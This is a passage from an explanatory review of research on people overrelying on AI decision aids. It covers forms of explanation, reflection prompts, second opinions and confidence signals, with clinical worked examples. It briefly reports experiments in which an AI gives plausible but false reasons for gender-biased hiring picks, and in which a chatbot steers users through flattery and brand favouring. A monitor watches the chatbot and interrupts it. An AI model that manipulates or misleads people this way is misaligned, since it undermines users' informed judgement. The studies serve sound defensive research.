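The fifth study measured how much people valued explanations. Participants chose repeatedly between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing one with an explanation for fewer credits. The lower offer rose each time they refused it and fell each time they accepted it. By the end, they were willing to give up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for a written one. The difference was worth only 2 cents, but they preferred the form that also reduced overreliance. In the fat-content experiment, by contrast, participants gave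 higher ratings to the less helpful form. Asking people to give something up for an explanation may therefore reveal more than asking whether they like it.

The blue path produced no overreliance, but only 15 people saw that version, and each received three wrong suggestions. If the true rate of overreliance were 5%, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing none in those 45 decisions. Also, a system that can detect that its path crosses a wall could look for another path instead. The result suggests that people will reject an answer they can see is wrong, but a real aid usually can't mark its own mistakes.

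Mazes also suit explanations unusually well, because anyone can check whether the exit is right by following the path to the end. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the highlights on images and text in most AI systems give incomplete information about how the model reached its answer. Their findings probably apply best where an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm. For example, an aid that searches a 200-page patient file and reports "penicillin allergy, recorded on page 140" saves the doctor hours of reading and lets her check the claim in a few seconds.

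### Similar examples and feature importance

A path drawn through a maze shows that the answer is right, but no explanation can do that for a chest X-ray. The doctor has to use her own knowledge, and some forms of explanation make this easier than others. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while using two forms of explanation. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on census data such as age and occupation. The other half guessed people's professions from their online biographies.

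Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then the same 16 with an AI. For eight of them, the explanation showed feature importance as a bar chart or coloured words. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar people in the AI's training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The AI was wrong on three of the eight cases in each set.

With feature-importance explanations, participants did no better than they had alone, and they overrelied on the AI. With similar examples, they overrelied less and did better than they or the AI had alone. They can't have achieved this just by copying the true answer from the most similar example, because copying would have been right only about 60% of the time.

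Participants' comments suggest why the forms differed. Some overrode the AI because they already had a strong view of the answer. One ignored a prediction about a truck driver because he believed the job paid well. Coloured words made it harder to form such a view because they drew attention away from the biography, while similar examples were easier to leave until later. One participant described scanning the pink and blue words instead of reading more of the text.

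Other participants overrode the AI because they disagreed with its reasons. Feature importance can help users judge those reasons, but only if they know how much each feature should matter. A bar chart in which age counts for more than education doesn't help someone who doesn't know which should matter more. When participants were unsure and saw nothing obviously wrong in the explanation, they tended to accept the prediction. Some also adjusted their interpretation to fit the prediction. One participant saw the prediction "professor" beside highlighted medical terms, decided the person could be a medical professor, and accepted it.

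A third reason was doubt about the AI's reliability in a particular case, and examples of similar cases can provide direct evidence about that reliability. Suppose the AI suggests pneumonia and shows two earlier patients with nearly identical X-rays. It had suggested pneumonia for both, but one had only a scar. The doctor now has a reason to look for a scar in this patient, which a heat map would not have given her.

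The experiment was small, with 78 decisions on wrong recommendations for each form, and thinking aloud may have made people more careful than usual. The researchers also made the AI easier to outperform by deliberately including many cases it got wrong. It was right on 62.5% of the cases in the experiment, compared with 81% and 75% on new data for the two tasks.

Still, in the fat-content experiment, where participants did not think aloud, people also did better with similar meals than with ingredient lists when the AI was wrong. But in an experiment by Wang and Yin, which Chen and colleagues cite, examples promoted appropriate reliance less than feature importance did. The studies used different kinds of examples and different tasks, so "example-based" is probably too broad a category to recommend as a whole. The version with the clearest rationale shows the true outcome of each earlier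 case, including cases the AI got wrong.

### Counterfactual and contrastive explanations

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are easy to confuse. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) explains that contrastive explanations usually answer "why not" questions, such as "Why pneumonia and not heart failure?" Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have led to a different recommendation.

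A counterfactual can help the doctor spot an error when she knows something about the feature it mentions. Suppose the aid recommends "no pneumonia" and adds that it would have recommended "pneumonia" if the patient's temperature had been above 38.5 °C. The doctor knows that the patient took paracetamol an hour ago, which lowers a fever, so she has good reason to distrust the recommendation. A feature-importance chart might have shown her that temperature mattered, but not that a fever would have reversed the recommendation.

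There is some evidence that counterfactual explanations reduce overreliance in clinical decisions. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) reports that Lee and Chew found 21% less overreliance with counterfactuals than with feature importance scores. This is encouraging, but a relative fall of 21% from a rate of 50% would still leave overreliance at about 40%, and the effect of counterfactuals when recommendations are correct also matters.

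Counterfactuals can give a single value ("with a temperature of 37.2 °C") or a range ("with any temperature below 37.8 °C"). *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared the two. Only ranges significantly increased people's reliance on the AI compared with no explanation, and the effect disappeared when key features of the case were hidden. This makes sense if people used the range to check the AI, since a temperature range is of little use to someone who can't see the patient's temperature. The study treated reliance as a sign of trust, but more reliance isn't always better.

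Contrastive explanations can address a mistake before the user makes it. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that predicts which answer a person is likely to choose and explains how the AI's choice differs from it. Suppose a patient has swollen ankles, and most junior doctors would diagnose heart failure but the AI diagnoses pneumonia. The contrastive explanation would say why the swelling doesn't point to heart failure in this case. An ordinary one-sided explanation would list the reasons for pneumonia without addressing the misconception about the ankles.

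In an experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations improved people's ability to make decisions on their own more than one-sided explanations did, and decisions made with the AI were no less accurate. In the nutrition experiments by Gajos and Mamykina, people learned only when the AI did not give a recommendation. The contrastive result suggests that designers may be able to keep the recommendation and still help people learn.

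Neither result shows how often people accepted wrong recommendations. If the patient has heart failure and the aid wrongly diagnoses pneumonia, a contrastive explanation gives the doctor reasons to reject the correct diagnosis. This could mislead her more than a general list of reasons for pneumonia would. Evaluators should therefore look separately at cases where the predicted human answer is right and the AI is wrong.

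### Rules and small samples

A doctor can see whether a patient meets both conditions of a rule such as "fever above 38.5 °C and a clouded patch on the X-ray, therefore pneumonia", but it is harder to judge how far to trust the rule. Software that learns rules from data usually reports two figures for each. *Confidence* is the share of cases meeting the conditions in which the conclusion was also true. *Support* is the share of all cases in the data that match both the conditions and the conclusion.

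In their review, Kliegr and colleagues discuss 20 biases that could distort how people read such rules. Several of them could make a longer rule seem more plausible than it should:

- Extra conditions can make a rule fit the reader's mental picture better. In a famous experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about discrimination. In their study, 85% of people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because the second group includes the first.
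- People may average probabilities when they should multiply them. If independent conditions each have an 80% chance of being true, two of them are both true 64% of the time and three are all true only 51% of the time. The average is 80% in both cases.
- Some people read "and" as if it joined two groups together. About a quarter did so in one experiment. To them, each added condition seems to make the rule cover more patients, when in fact it covers the same number or fewer.

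People don't always find longer rules more plausible, since a condition that seems only weakly related to the conclusion can have the opposite effect. Longer rules can also be more accurate for the patients they cover, but they typically rest on fewer cases, which people tend to ignore. Tversky and Kahneman asked people which of two hospitals would have more days on which over 60% of newborns were boys. Only 22% correctly chose the smaller hospital, where the daily share varies more by chance.

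Suppose the doctor's aid has learned two rules from the records of 10,000 patients. The long rule has five conditions. Ten patients met all five, and the rule was right for nine of them. The short rule has only two conditions, which 1,000 patients met, and it was right for 850 of them.

| | Long rule | Short rule |
|---|---|---|
| As percentages | Confidence 90%, support 0.09% | Confidence 85%, support 8.5% |
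| As counts | Right in 9 of 10 cases | Right in 850 of 1,000 cases |
| After one more error | 9 of 11 (82%) | 850 of 1,001 (85%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 60% to 98% | 83% to 87% |

The long rule looks better in percentage terms, but one more error would put it behind. A rule whose true accuracy is only 70% has about a 15% chance of being right in at least 9 of 10 cases. If the software tried 100 such rules, about 15 would look as good as this one, and it would be likely to display those.

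We can also account for sample size when estimating each rule's accuracy. If every level of accuracy was equally plausible beforehand, the best estimate is (correct cases + 1) ÷ (all cases + 2). That gives 10 ÷ 12, or 83%, for the long rule and 851 ÷ 1,002, or 85%, for the short one. The short rule now ranks higher, but the difference is too small to matter much. It matters more that the doctor knows far less about the long rule than "90%" suggests.

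Kliegr and colleagues recommend displaying counts, because people make fewer errors with frequencies than with probabilities. They also suggest using support to calculate a confidence interval, removing redundant rules and weak conditions, and wording "and" less ambiguously. They took these ideas from psychology and say the ideas need further validation.

Some techniques have at least been tested in experiments on reasoning problems. Presenting such problems as frequencies reduced errors like the one in the Linda problem, and in some cases eliminated them. Paying people for correct answers cut the error rate from 58% to 33% in one study, while training in logic helped but left many errors. However, the Linda problem is very different from a rule on a hospital screen, and Ma, whose survey covers work up to May 2022, notes that user studies have examined rules less than examples or feature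 importance.

A few items on the list have direct evidence from people working with AI. The maze experiments support paying people for accuracy. The review also suggests interfaces that slow people down and guidance to consider evidence on both sides to counter confirmation bias. Experiments with similar designs, the forcing functions and evaluative AI described earlier, had mixed results and didn't measure confirmation bias itself. Counts and intervals are easy to add, so a hospital could reasonably use them before anyone has tested them there, but it shouldn't assume they will reduce overreliance.

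### Plausible reasons from a biased AI

The paracetamol example rested on the assumption that the counterfactual named a feature that affected the recommendation. Kuhl and Bush tested what happens when the stated reason is irrelevant. Their participants played hiring managers and made 60 choices, each between two candidates, with an AI's recommendations only for the middle 20. Each candidate had a portrait and scores for experience, references, soft skills and education.

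When the two candidates were a man and a woman, the AI always recommended the man for some participants and always the woman for others. Half of the participants also received a counterfactual, such as "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B." The software found a feature on which the rejected candidate had scored lower and presented it as the reason. But the AI had chosen by gender, so a higher score for education would not have changed the recommendation.

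Only eight of the 294 participants in the analysis noticed any systematic bias. On average, participants followed the AI about 70% of the time. The counterfactuals made no significant difference to how often participants followed the AI or how much they trusted it.

After the AI was removed, people who had received its recommendations without explanations shifted towards its bias in their own decisions. If the AI had favoured men, for example, they now chose men more often. Those who had received counterfactuals shifted in the opposite direction. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations may have provoked a reaction against the AI's bias, perhaps without people being aware of it. Overcorrection is still a bias, so counterfactuals would not solve the problem.

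The after-effect needs replication. To separate bias from merit, the researchers counted only decisions between candidates with equal total scores, which left 130 participants. The difference between candidates' totals had a standard deviation of about 5 points, which implies roughly one tie per person in each set of 20 decisions, so each person's "shift" depends on very few choices. The contrast between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the reversal was unexpected.

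The failure to notice the gender bias is easier to explain, because it was visible only across many decisions, while each explanation dealt with one pair and gave a reason that sounded fair. The same could happen with the doctor's aid. If it has learned to recommend "pneumonia" whenever the film comes from the portable scanner used for very sick patients, a counterfactual about temperature would hide the problem. The doctor is unlikely to discover it one patient at a time, so the hospital would have to compare the aid's errors across scanners, or change the scanner label in test cases and see whether the recommendation changes.

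### Tone

Language models can now write the same explanation in almost any style. Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, tested whether the style affects people's judgements. In three online experiments, 292 people rated how much they wanted to see fictional films, 338 rated their agreement with positions on controversial topics such as school uniforms, and 215 estimated how likely defendants were to reoffend.

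Participants judged each item three times, first with no explanation, then with a neutral one, and then with the same content in the tone assigned to their group. That tone was neutral again, formal, authoritative, humorous, or, depending on the experiment, casual or romantic. For example, a humorous explanation for a low-risk defendant began "At 51, this person's more into knitting than committing crimes".

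Tone had a clear overall effect on judgements only for the controversial topics. The neutral explanations had increased support for the position they argued for, and the humorous versions moved people back away from it. The change in agreement in the humorous group differed significantly from the changes in the neutral, formal and authoritative groups. An authoritative tone did not make the AI significantly more persuasive.

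Film ratings and risk estimates showed no overall effect of tone, but some subgroups may have responded to it. Older participants tended to rate films higher after formal advertisements and lower after romantic ones (correlations of about 0.3 and -0.3). The risk experiment had fewer participants than planned, so it could have missed a modest effect.

The experiments measured changes in judgement, not acceptance of wrong advice, so they don't show that any tone reduces overreliance. A joke that makes an explanation less convincing would presumably do so even when the recommendation is right. Designers have little reason to add jokes, but keeping the tone constant helps when they compare forms of explanation. If a new counterfactual explanation is also chattier than the old heat map, the evaluator won't know whether the form or the tone changed the results.

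### Signs that an explanation persuades without informing

An explanation that informs helps people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. One that merely persuades makes them accept more of both. Suppose a hospital compares two forms of explanation with the recommendation alone, using an aid that is right for 80% of patients, and gets these invented results:

| | Recommendation alone | With heat map | With similar cases |
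|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 85% | 92% | 86% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 60% | 70% | 45% |
| Difference | 25 points | 22 points | 41 points |
| Team accuracy | 76% | 80% | 80% |
| Team accuracy if the aid were right for only 60% | 67% | 67% | 74% |

Heat maps and similar cases each raise team accuracy by about 4 points, but the heat map only makes doctors agree with the aid more often, which helps as long as the aid is usually right. If the aid became less accurate, perhaps after the hospital bought a new scanner, and the doctors kept behaving the same way, the heat map would no longer help, but the similar cases still would.

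Other results that should make an evaluator suspicious include these:

- **A meaningless explanation works just as well.** In a simulation, the evaluator can give some doctors a heat map that belongs to a different patient. If they accept recommendations as often as they do with the real map, its content isn't affecting their decisions.
- **Confidence rises on cases people get wrong.** An informative explanation should make doctors less sure of a wrong recommendation, even when they don't overrule it.
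- **People's reasons only repeat the explanation.** A doctor who writes "shadow in the lower left lung" may just have read the aid's output. One who writes "the shadow was already there last year" has checked it against something else.

Decision times are harder to interpret. A doctor who accepts a wrong recommendation in five seconds probably didn't check it, but she may reject one just as quickly if the explanation makes the error obvious. The maze experiments suggest measuring how quickly and how often people reject wrong recommendations. With a good form of explanation, people should reject them faster and more often than they do with the recommendation alone.

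## Asking people to reason before they accept

Even a clear explanation can't help a doctor who doesn't look at it, so some designers give her a small task that she can't finish properly without thinking about the aid's output. A delay, or a request for her own diagnosis first, also interrupts quick acceptance, but neither gives her anything specific to do with the recommendation once it appears. The prompts below give her such a task and, unlike evaluative AI, still show her the recommendation.

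| Prompt | What the doctor does on screen | Bias it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Name an assumption | Picks or types something the aid took for granted, such as that the clouded patch is new | Automation bias |
| What if? | Picks the finding that matters most and types what would follow if it were wrong | Automation bias |
| Consider the opposite | Types the best reason why "pneumonia" might be wrong | Anchoring and confirmation bias |
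| Answer a question | Answers "Was this patch on last year's film?" instead of reading that the patch is new | Automation bias |
| Hear an opposing case | Reads a second opinion, or an argument for heart failure, before confirming "pneumonia" | Anchoring and confirmation bias |

Most of the experiments counted errors, so they can show whether a prompt helped but not which bias it reduced.

### Assumptions and what-ifs

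Many AI tools now show a plan of their proposed steps before or alongside a long piece of work. In principle, a user can check six steps faster than a 500-word draft. But a wrong plan can look as plausible as a right one, and users may accept it just as readily.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two prompts on such plans with 214 online participants in the UK and the US. Everyone reviewed the same AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as tidying the minutes of a council meeting or finding the main themes in a set of product reviews. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans: an incorrect step, a missing step, or irrelevant extra steps. The drafts followed the plans, including the errors.

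Participants rated how ready the output was for use, did the exercise for their group, rated the output again and wrote feedback. The exercises were:

- **Assumptions (45 people).** They chose a step and said what the AI must have assumed, by picking an option or typing their own. One step was compulsory and the rest were optional.
- **What-if (50 people).** They chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
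- **Both (59 people).** They did the assumptions exercise and then the what-if exercise.
- **Control (60 people).** They clicked "Proceed".

The researchers then checked the written feedback against the planted errors. The assumptions group accepted faulty work least often and the what-if group most often. That difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons), and the reported effect size implies a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. But no group differed significantly from the control group, so Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance" rests on its comparison with the what-if prompt. The control group fell between the two, so part of the gap could be due to the what-if prompt increasing overreliance.

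The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit over the control group. Detecting a drop in overreliance from 50% to 40% takes about 390 independent decisions per group, but the assumptions group made only 135 decisions on faulty plans, three per person.

Dropout may also have skewed the comparison. The researchers assigned people to groups in rotation, so the groups must have started at about the same size. If the control group finished with 60 people and the assumptions group with 45, at least a quarter of the assumptions group left before the end. If the impatient ones left, the rest would look more careful even if the prompt had no effect.

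### A model that contradicts the raw results

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that accounts for repeated answers by the same person, differences between tasks, and personality. It predicts whether someone's feedback was accurate, meaning they found the planted error or correctly saw that there was none. In this model, the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the control group (odds ratio 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75). In the raw data, however, the assumptions group was the most accurate.

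| | Assumptions | Both | Control | What-if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in the raw data (1 = most accurate) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Accuracy according to the model | 33% | 42% | 52% | 58% |
| Accuracy if the model's outcome is reversed | 67% | 58% | 48% | 42% |

Adjusting for personality can change a ranking, but it would be strange for it to reverse the whole ranking in a randomised experiment where everyone did the same tasks. The order of the tasks is also reversed, because participants were less accurate on the tasks with planted errors, yet the model's estimated odds of accuracy are higher for those tasks.

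The simplest explanation is that someone coded the outcome backwards, so that the model predicts inaccurate feedback. One sentence in the appendix describes the result as fewer incorrect judgements, and another describes it as lower accuracy. A reversal would also explain the published finding that participants who reported more open-minded thinking in a questionnaire were less accurate. It would mean that they were more accurate, which is easier to believe.

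If the coding is backwards, the odds ratio becomes 1 ÷ 0.45, or 2.2 in favour of the assumptions prompt, with p = 0.002. That would be good evidence that the prompt works better than a "Proceed" button. But the same appendix reports p = 0.33 for a direct comparison between those two groups, which is hard to reconcile with that result. It also reports a lower p-value, 0.06, for the smaller gap between the assumptions group and the group that did both exercises, so some of the labels may be swapped.

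Anyone with the data could probably settle this quickly. For now, the raw results suggest that asking about assumptions works better than asking "what if?" for plans like these, but they don't show whether it works better than asking nothing.

Interviews with 12 other people, who thought aloud while using both prompts and the control version, offer some clues about why the prompts might differ. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. After seeing the assumptions prompt, they went back to a step in the plan that seemed to rely on information the source didn't contain. People mostly used the what-if prompt to double-check the plan's logic and seldom traced the consequences of a change. Some found it tiring or intrusive.

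The wording of the what-if prompt may also matter. Asking what would happen if a critical step failed assumes that the step belongs in the plan, so people have little reason to ask whether the step is wrong or another is missing. For example, a doctor can consider what would happen if the X-ray were unreadable without asking whether the aid misread it.

Ghosh and colleagues write that users found the what-if prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, but the ratings did not differ significantly. Only the two prompts combined scored significantly higher than either alone. In the interviews, six people preferred the assumptions prompt and four preferred the what-if prompt.

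### Considering the opposite

Considering the opposite means looking for reasons why one's current answer might be wrong, which should counter confirmation bias.

An experiment on police investigations shows that telling people to reason before they accept a conclusion may not be enough. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, 293 participants rated the guilt of an innocent suspect. The researchers urged some to focus on the evidence instead of the suspect, some to try to falsify their beliefs, and some to do both. None of these instructions made the ratings more accurate, although most participants passed checks that they had taken the instructions in. The researchers suspect the instructions were too brief to shift an entrenched bias. They also warn that short but demanding instructions can add to people's mental load and push them back towards intuition.

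Results are also mixed in two medical education studies whose participants worked without AI. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals who were taught about cognitive errors and how to counter them made fewer diagnostic errors in a randomised trial with written cases. In the other study, teaching medical students cognitive forcing strategies did not reduce their errors.

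A narrower request might work better than a general one. Asking the doctor "Could this be something else?" encourages her to be open-minded but doesn't show her where to look. Asking her to name one finding in the file that doesn't fit pneumonia directs her to the blood test. This also fits the cost-benefit account, since the narrower request leaves her less to plan.

The designer must also decide whether the prompt should have users question the aid's answer or their own. Suppose the aid suggests a diagnosis of pneumonia but the doctor already favours heart failure. Asking her why the aid might be wrong invites her to defend her own view, which worsens confirmation bias and will often lead her to reject a correct recommendation. The prompt should ask for evidence against the answer she is about to give, whether or not it matches the aid's.

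### Questions in place of claims

People can skip a claim such as "The patch is new", but to answer "Was this patch on last year's film?" they have to think, or at least guess. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Danry and colleagues that tested this idea by asking participants to judge whether reasoning was sound. Participants did better when the AI framed its assessment as a question than when it gave a causal explanation or no feedback.

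The mechanism is probably similar to the one in Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments, where people learned only when they had to take the last step themselves. But judging an argument is a favourable test, because people can often find the flaw in the argument itself. The doctor, by contrast, can answer the question about last year's film only if the hospital has it and she can open it easily.

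A question also directs attention, sometimes to the wrong place. If the aid has overlooked the patient's swollen ankles, a question about the patch won't lead the clinician to them. Some questions, such as "Doesn't the fever suggest pneumonia?", are really claims. Evaluators should therefore test questions based on wrong analyses as well as right ones.

An AI can also leave the last step to the user by reporting what it detected without prescribing a response. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts, who decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI gave descriptive flags instead,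 their decisions stayed unbiased. The flags required no extra work from users, so they may suit busy settings better than a prompt would.

### Second opinions and devil's advocates

A second opinion comes from a colleague or another AI that has judged the same case. It is useful mainly because disagreements show a doctor which X-rays deserve a closer look. Suppose two aids each classify 100 patients as having pneumonia or not, each is right about 80 of them, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 68 patients and be right about 64 of those. They will disagree on the other 32, which include 16 of the first aid's 20 errors.

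Two AIs trained on similar data will probably share many errors, though. If both are wrong about the same 14 patients, they disagree on only 12, and those disagreements expose just 6 of the first AI's 20 errors. For the other 14, the second AI's agreement looks like independent confirmation. The second AI should at least receive the case without the first AI's answer or the doctor's, since Everett's physicians found their own diagnoses copied into the chatbot's list.

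*Does More Advice Help?* tested second opinions. When people always saw one beside the AI's recommendation, they overrelied less on the AI but also rejected more of its correct recommendations, whether the second opinion came from another person or another AI. When people could choose when to ask for a peer's opinion, overreliance sometimes fell without an increase in rejected correct recommendations. They may have asked mainly when they already had doubts.

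Unlike a second opinion, a devil's advocate always argues against the recommendation. On screen, the doctor might read a short case for heart failure and have to respond to it before she can confirm "pneumonia". A language model can write such a case for almost any patient, even when the recommendation is correct. If the aid is right for 80% of patients, the advocate will argue for the wrong answer in 80% of cases. By the break-even rule, it then helps overall only if it lowers acceptance of wrong recommendations by more than four times as many percentage points as it lowers acceptance of correct ones.

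Once a doctor knows that the devil's advocate always objects to the AI aid's advice, an objection alone gives her no evidence that the advice is wrong. Only the content of the objection can help, so it should cite things she can check, such as a particular blood test result, rather than just sound convincing. A designer could also have the devil's advocate object only when a second model disagrees with the aid. Doctors would then see fewer objections, and a larger share of them would be justified.

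### When more thinking doesn't help

Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 participants made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues similarly found in the meal experiment that forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more.

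A pause or a question may not work well against this kind of bias. As in Kuhl and Bush's hiring experiment, the bias may be visible only across many decisions, so thinking hard about one patient may not expose it. Descriptive flags did protect people's decisions in the earlier experiment on mental health crises, perhaps because the flags left out the biased step from observation to action. This comparison is only suggestive, since the two studies' participants and tasks may have differed in other ways.

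Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether a prompt to reflect works better when people must also write a response. Their 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. In two of the five groups, a separate program monitored the conversation and interrupted when it detected steering. One of these groups saw only a prompt to reflect, while the other also had to write a response before continuing.

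| Group | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 71.7% |
| Prompt to reflect | 53.7% |
| Prompt to reflect, with a required response | 63.0% |

Only the prompt that didn't require a written response differed significantly from no intervention. The two prompts did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.194), so the experiment doesn't show that writing did harm. Thirty people per group may have been too few to detect a small benefit from writing, but the results give designers no reason to assume that a more demanding prompt protects people better.

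### How prompts fail, and the traces they leave

A prompt can fail because people stop thinking about it, because it makes them suspicious of everything, or because answering it takes too much effort. An evaluator can check the interface's log for signs of each problem.

| Failure | Signs in the log |
|---|---|
| Ritual clicking | Answers take a second or two; the same option or typed text comes up for every patient; people no longer open optional steps |
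| Suspicion of correct advice | People overrule more correct recommendations; they change their minds about as often when the AI is right as when it is wrong |
| Overload | Answers to the last prompt get shorter; accuracy falls on long cases or late in a shift; more people leave cases unfinished |

People who see the same prompt many times may start to click through it without thinking. Ghosh's participants, on average, explored the assumptions behind more than one step of each plan, although only one was compulsory. That suggests real engagement, but they reviewed only five plans in about an hour, and good feedback could earn them a bonus. A doctor may see the same prompt on her five-hundredth X-ray. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research that found people tune out repeated warnings, but more slowly when the warnings' appearance varies. The same may be true of prompts.

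An experienced doctor may answer quickly and well, so speed alone doesn't prove that a doctor has stopped reading. A better test is to include an implausible option now and then, and an evaluator could track how often people choose it from week to week. Ghosh's lists of possible assumptions contained one such distractor per step. Typed answers are harder to fake than clicks, but a doctor can still paste "clinically consistent" into 40 files in a row without considering each case.

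**Suspicion of correct advice.** Repeatedly asking a doctor why the aid might be wrong implies that it often is. Designers can measure the effect by recording whether she is inclined to accept each recommendation before the prompt and what she decides afterwards. Suppose that, out of 100 patients, she is inclined to accept 76 of the 80 correct recommendations and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. After the prompt, she rejects six of each that she would have accepted. That is 40% of the wrong recommendations she was inclined to accept and only 8% of the correct ones, so the prompt makes her doubt wrong recommendations more than correct ones. Her total number of errors stays the same, however, because she avoids six and adds six.

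How often people change their minds is a poor measure of success, because a revision can make a judgment worse. In Ghosh's study, the assumptions group revised its ratings of the AI's work significantly more often than the control group did, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for individual differences.

Adding a second prompt may overload users. Ghosh's participants rated the combination of prompts as the most helpful, but also as more mentally demanding than the assumptions prompt alone, and it didn't significantly reduce overreliance compared with the control group or either prompt alone. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that several prompts may divide people's attention too much. In real work, people can also stop using the tool. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes the psychologist Giuseppe Riva, who expects professionals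 in high-stakes fields to tolerate more friction but says that people doing routine tasks usually abandon demanding systems.

Short answers to the second of two prompts could mean that people are tired, or that the second prompt needs fewer words. Switching the order for half of the users would separate the two explanations. If whichever prompt comes last gets the shorter answers, the designer should remove one prompt and check whether people still catch as many errors.

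## Warnings, accuracy figures, confidence signals and training

Prompts make the doctor think about a recommendation, but they give her no new facts about the aid. If she believes it is right for 99 patients in 100, she can answer every prompt conscientiously and still see little reason to change her mind. Designers can tell her four things that might help:

| What she learns | Example | What it can correct | What it can't correct |
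|---|---|---|---|
| How often the aid is right | "Right for 80 of 100 patients" | Following the aid too often or too seldom overall | She still doesn't know which 20 answers are wrong |
| How sure the aid is of this case | "62% confident" | Checking every patient equally, or checking none | Errors the aid makes with high confidence |
| What kinds of error it makes | "Often mistakes old scars for pneumonia" | Trusting the aid where it is weak | Errors nobody has discovered yet |
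| How good she is herself | "You were right on 65 of 100 test films" | Overruling a better aid, or deferring to a worse one | She still doesn't know who is right about this patient |

A notice such as "AI can make mistakes" also concerns overall accuracy, but it gives no figure. It encourages doctors to trust the aid less, whether they already distrust it or trust it blindly.

### Accuracy figures and general warnings

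In the worked example of the hospital's remedy, the doctor and the aid disagreed about 42 patients, and the aid was right about 30 of them. Suppose a warning makes her keep her own answer in ten disagreements where she would otherwise have switched, whether or not the aid is right. On average, about seven of those switches would have corrected a mistake and three would have introduced one. With the warning, she therefore makes about four fewer correct diagnoses.

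More generally, if the aid is right in a share *b* of disagreements, switching to its answer indiscriminately gains an average of 2*b* − 1 correct decisions per switch. Wang and Baiocchi derive the same expression, with the algorithm's overall accuracy in place of *b*, for two models in which experience changes how often people defer to an algorithm but not which advice they follow. In their model of "calibrated reliance", each switch gains more as people gradually learn which recommendations to accept. A warning that only makes people more suspicious helps if the aid is wrong in most disagreements, but hospitals are unlikely to buy such an aid.

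An accuracy figure can also raise trust. If the doctor thinks the aid is right for 60% of patients and learns that the true figure is 80%, she will probably accept more of its recommendations, including wrong ones. That increases her overreliance, but her diagnoses may still improve.

An accuracy figure should describe the kind of patients the doctor treats. An aid that is right for 82% of a hospital's patients might be right for 85% of those on ordinary wards but only 55% of the 10% in intensive care. An intensive care doctor would be better off seeing no accuracy figure than seeing "82%".

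### Confidence in a particular case

A confidence figure is well calibrated if it matches how often the aid is right. For example, the aid should be right in about 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. To be useful, the figure also has to be lower when the aid is wrong than when it is right. An aid that is right on 80 of 100 films could display "80%" beside every film and be perfectly calibrated, but the doctor would learn nothing about which films to check.

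Suppose the aid shows a red light when its confidence is low, and the light comes on for 14 of its 20 wrong recommendations and 8 of its 80 correct ones. As in the earlier example, checks take three minutes each and expose half of the errors. If the doctor checks all 100 patients, she finds one error every half hour. If she checks only the 22 with a red light, she spends 66 minutes and finds 7 errors, or one about every nine minutes, but she misses all six errors among the other 78 patients.

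As the aid improves, a larger share of the same light's warnings are false alarms. If the aid is right for 95% of patients and the light reacts to right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, it turns red for 130 of every 1,000 patients, and 95 of those warnings are false alarms. Doctors who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore the light, a problem known in medicine as alert fatigue.

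Colours also make small differences in confidence look large, as the red triangles seemed to do for the veterinary radiologists. The radiologists could also see the exact confidence score, so adding a number beside a traffic light may not prevent this.

### A traffic light for physicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that combined an accuracy figure with a confidence signal. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 when they wanted to. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The control group saw the recommendations without the accuracy figure or the confidence signal. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged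 to scored the diagnostic reasoning.

The trial's registration, copied on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes what the other group saw. When a physician opened the panel with the recommendation, the top line gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets. Below it was a coloured signal for that case. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) had each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

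- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the datasets.
- Orange meant that it was above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green meant 100%.

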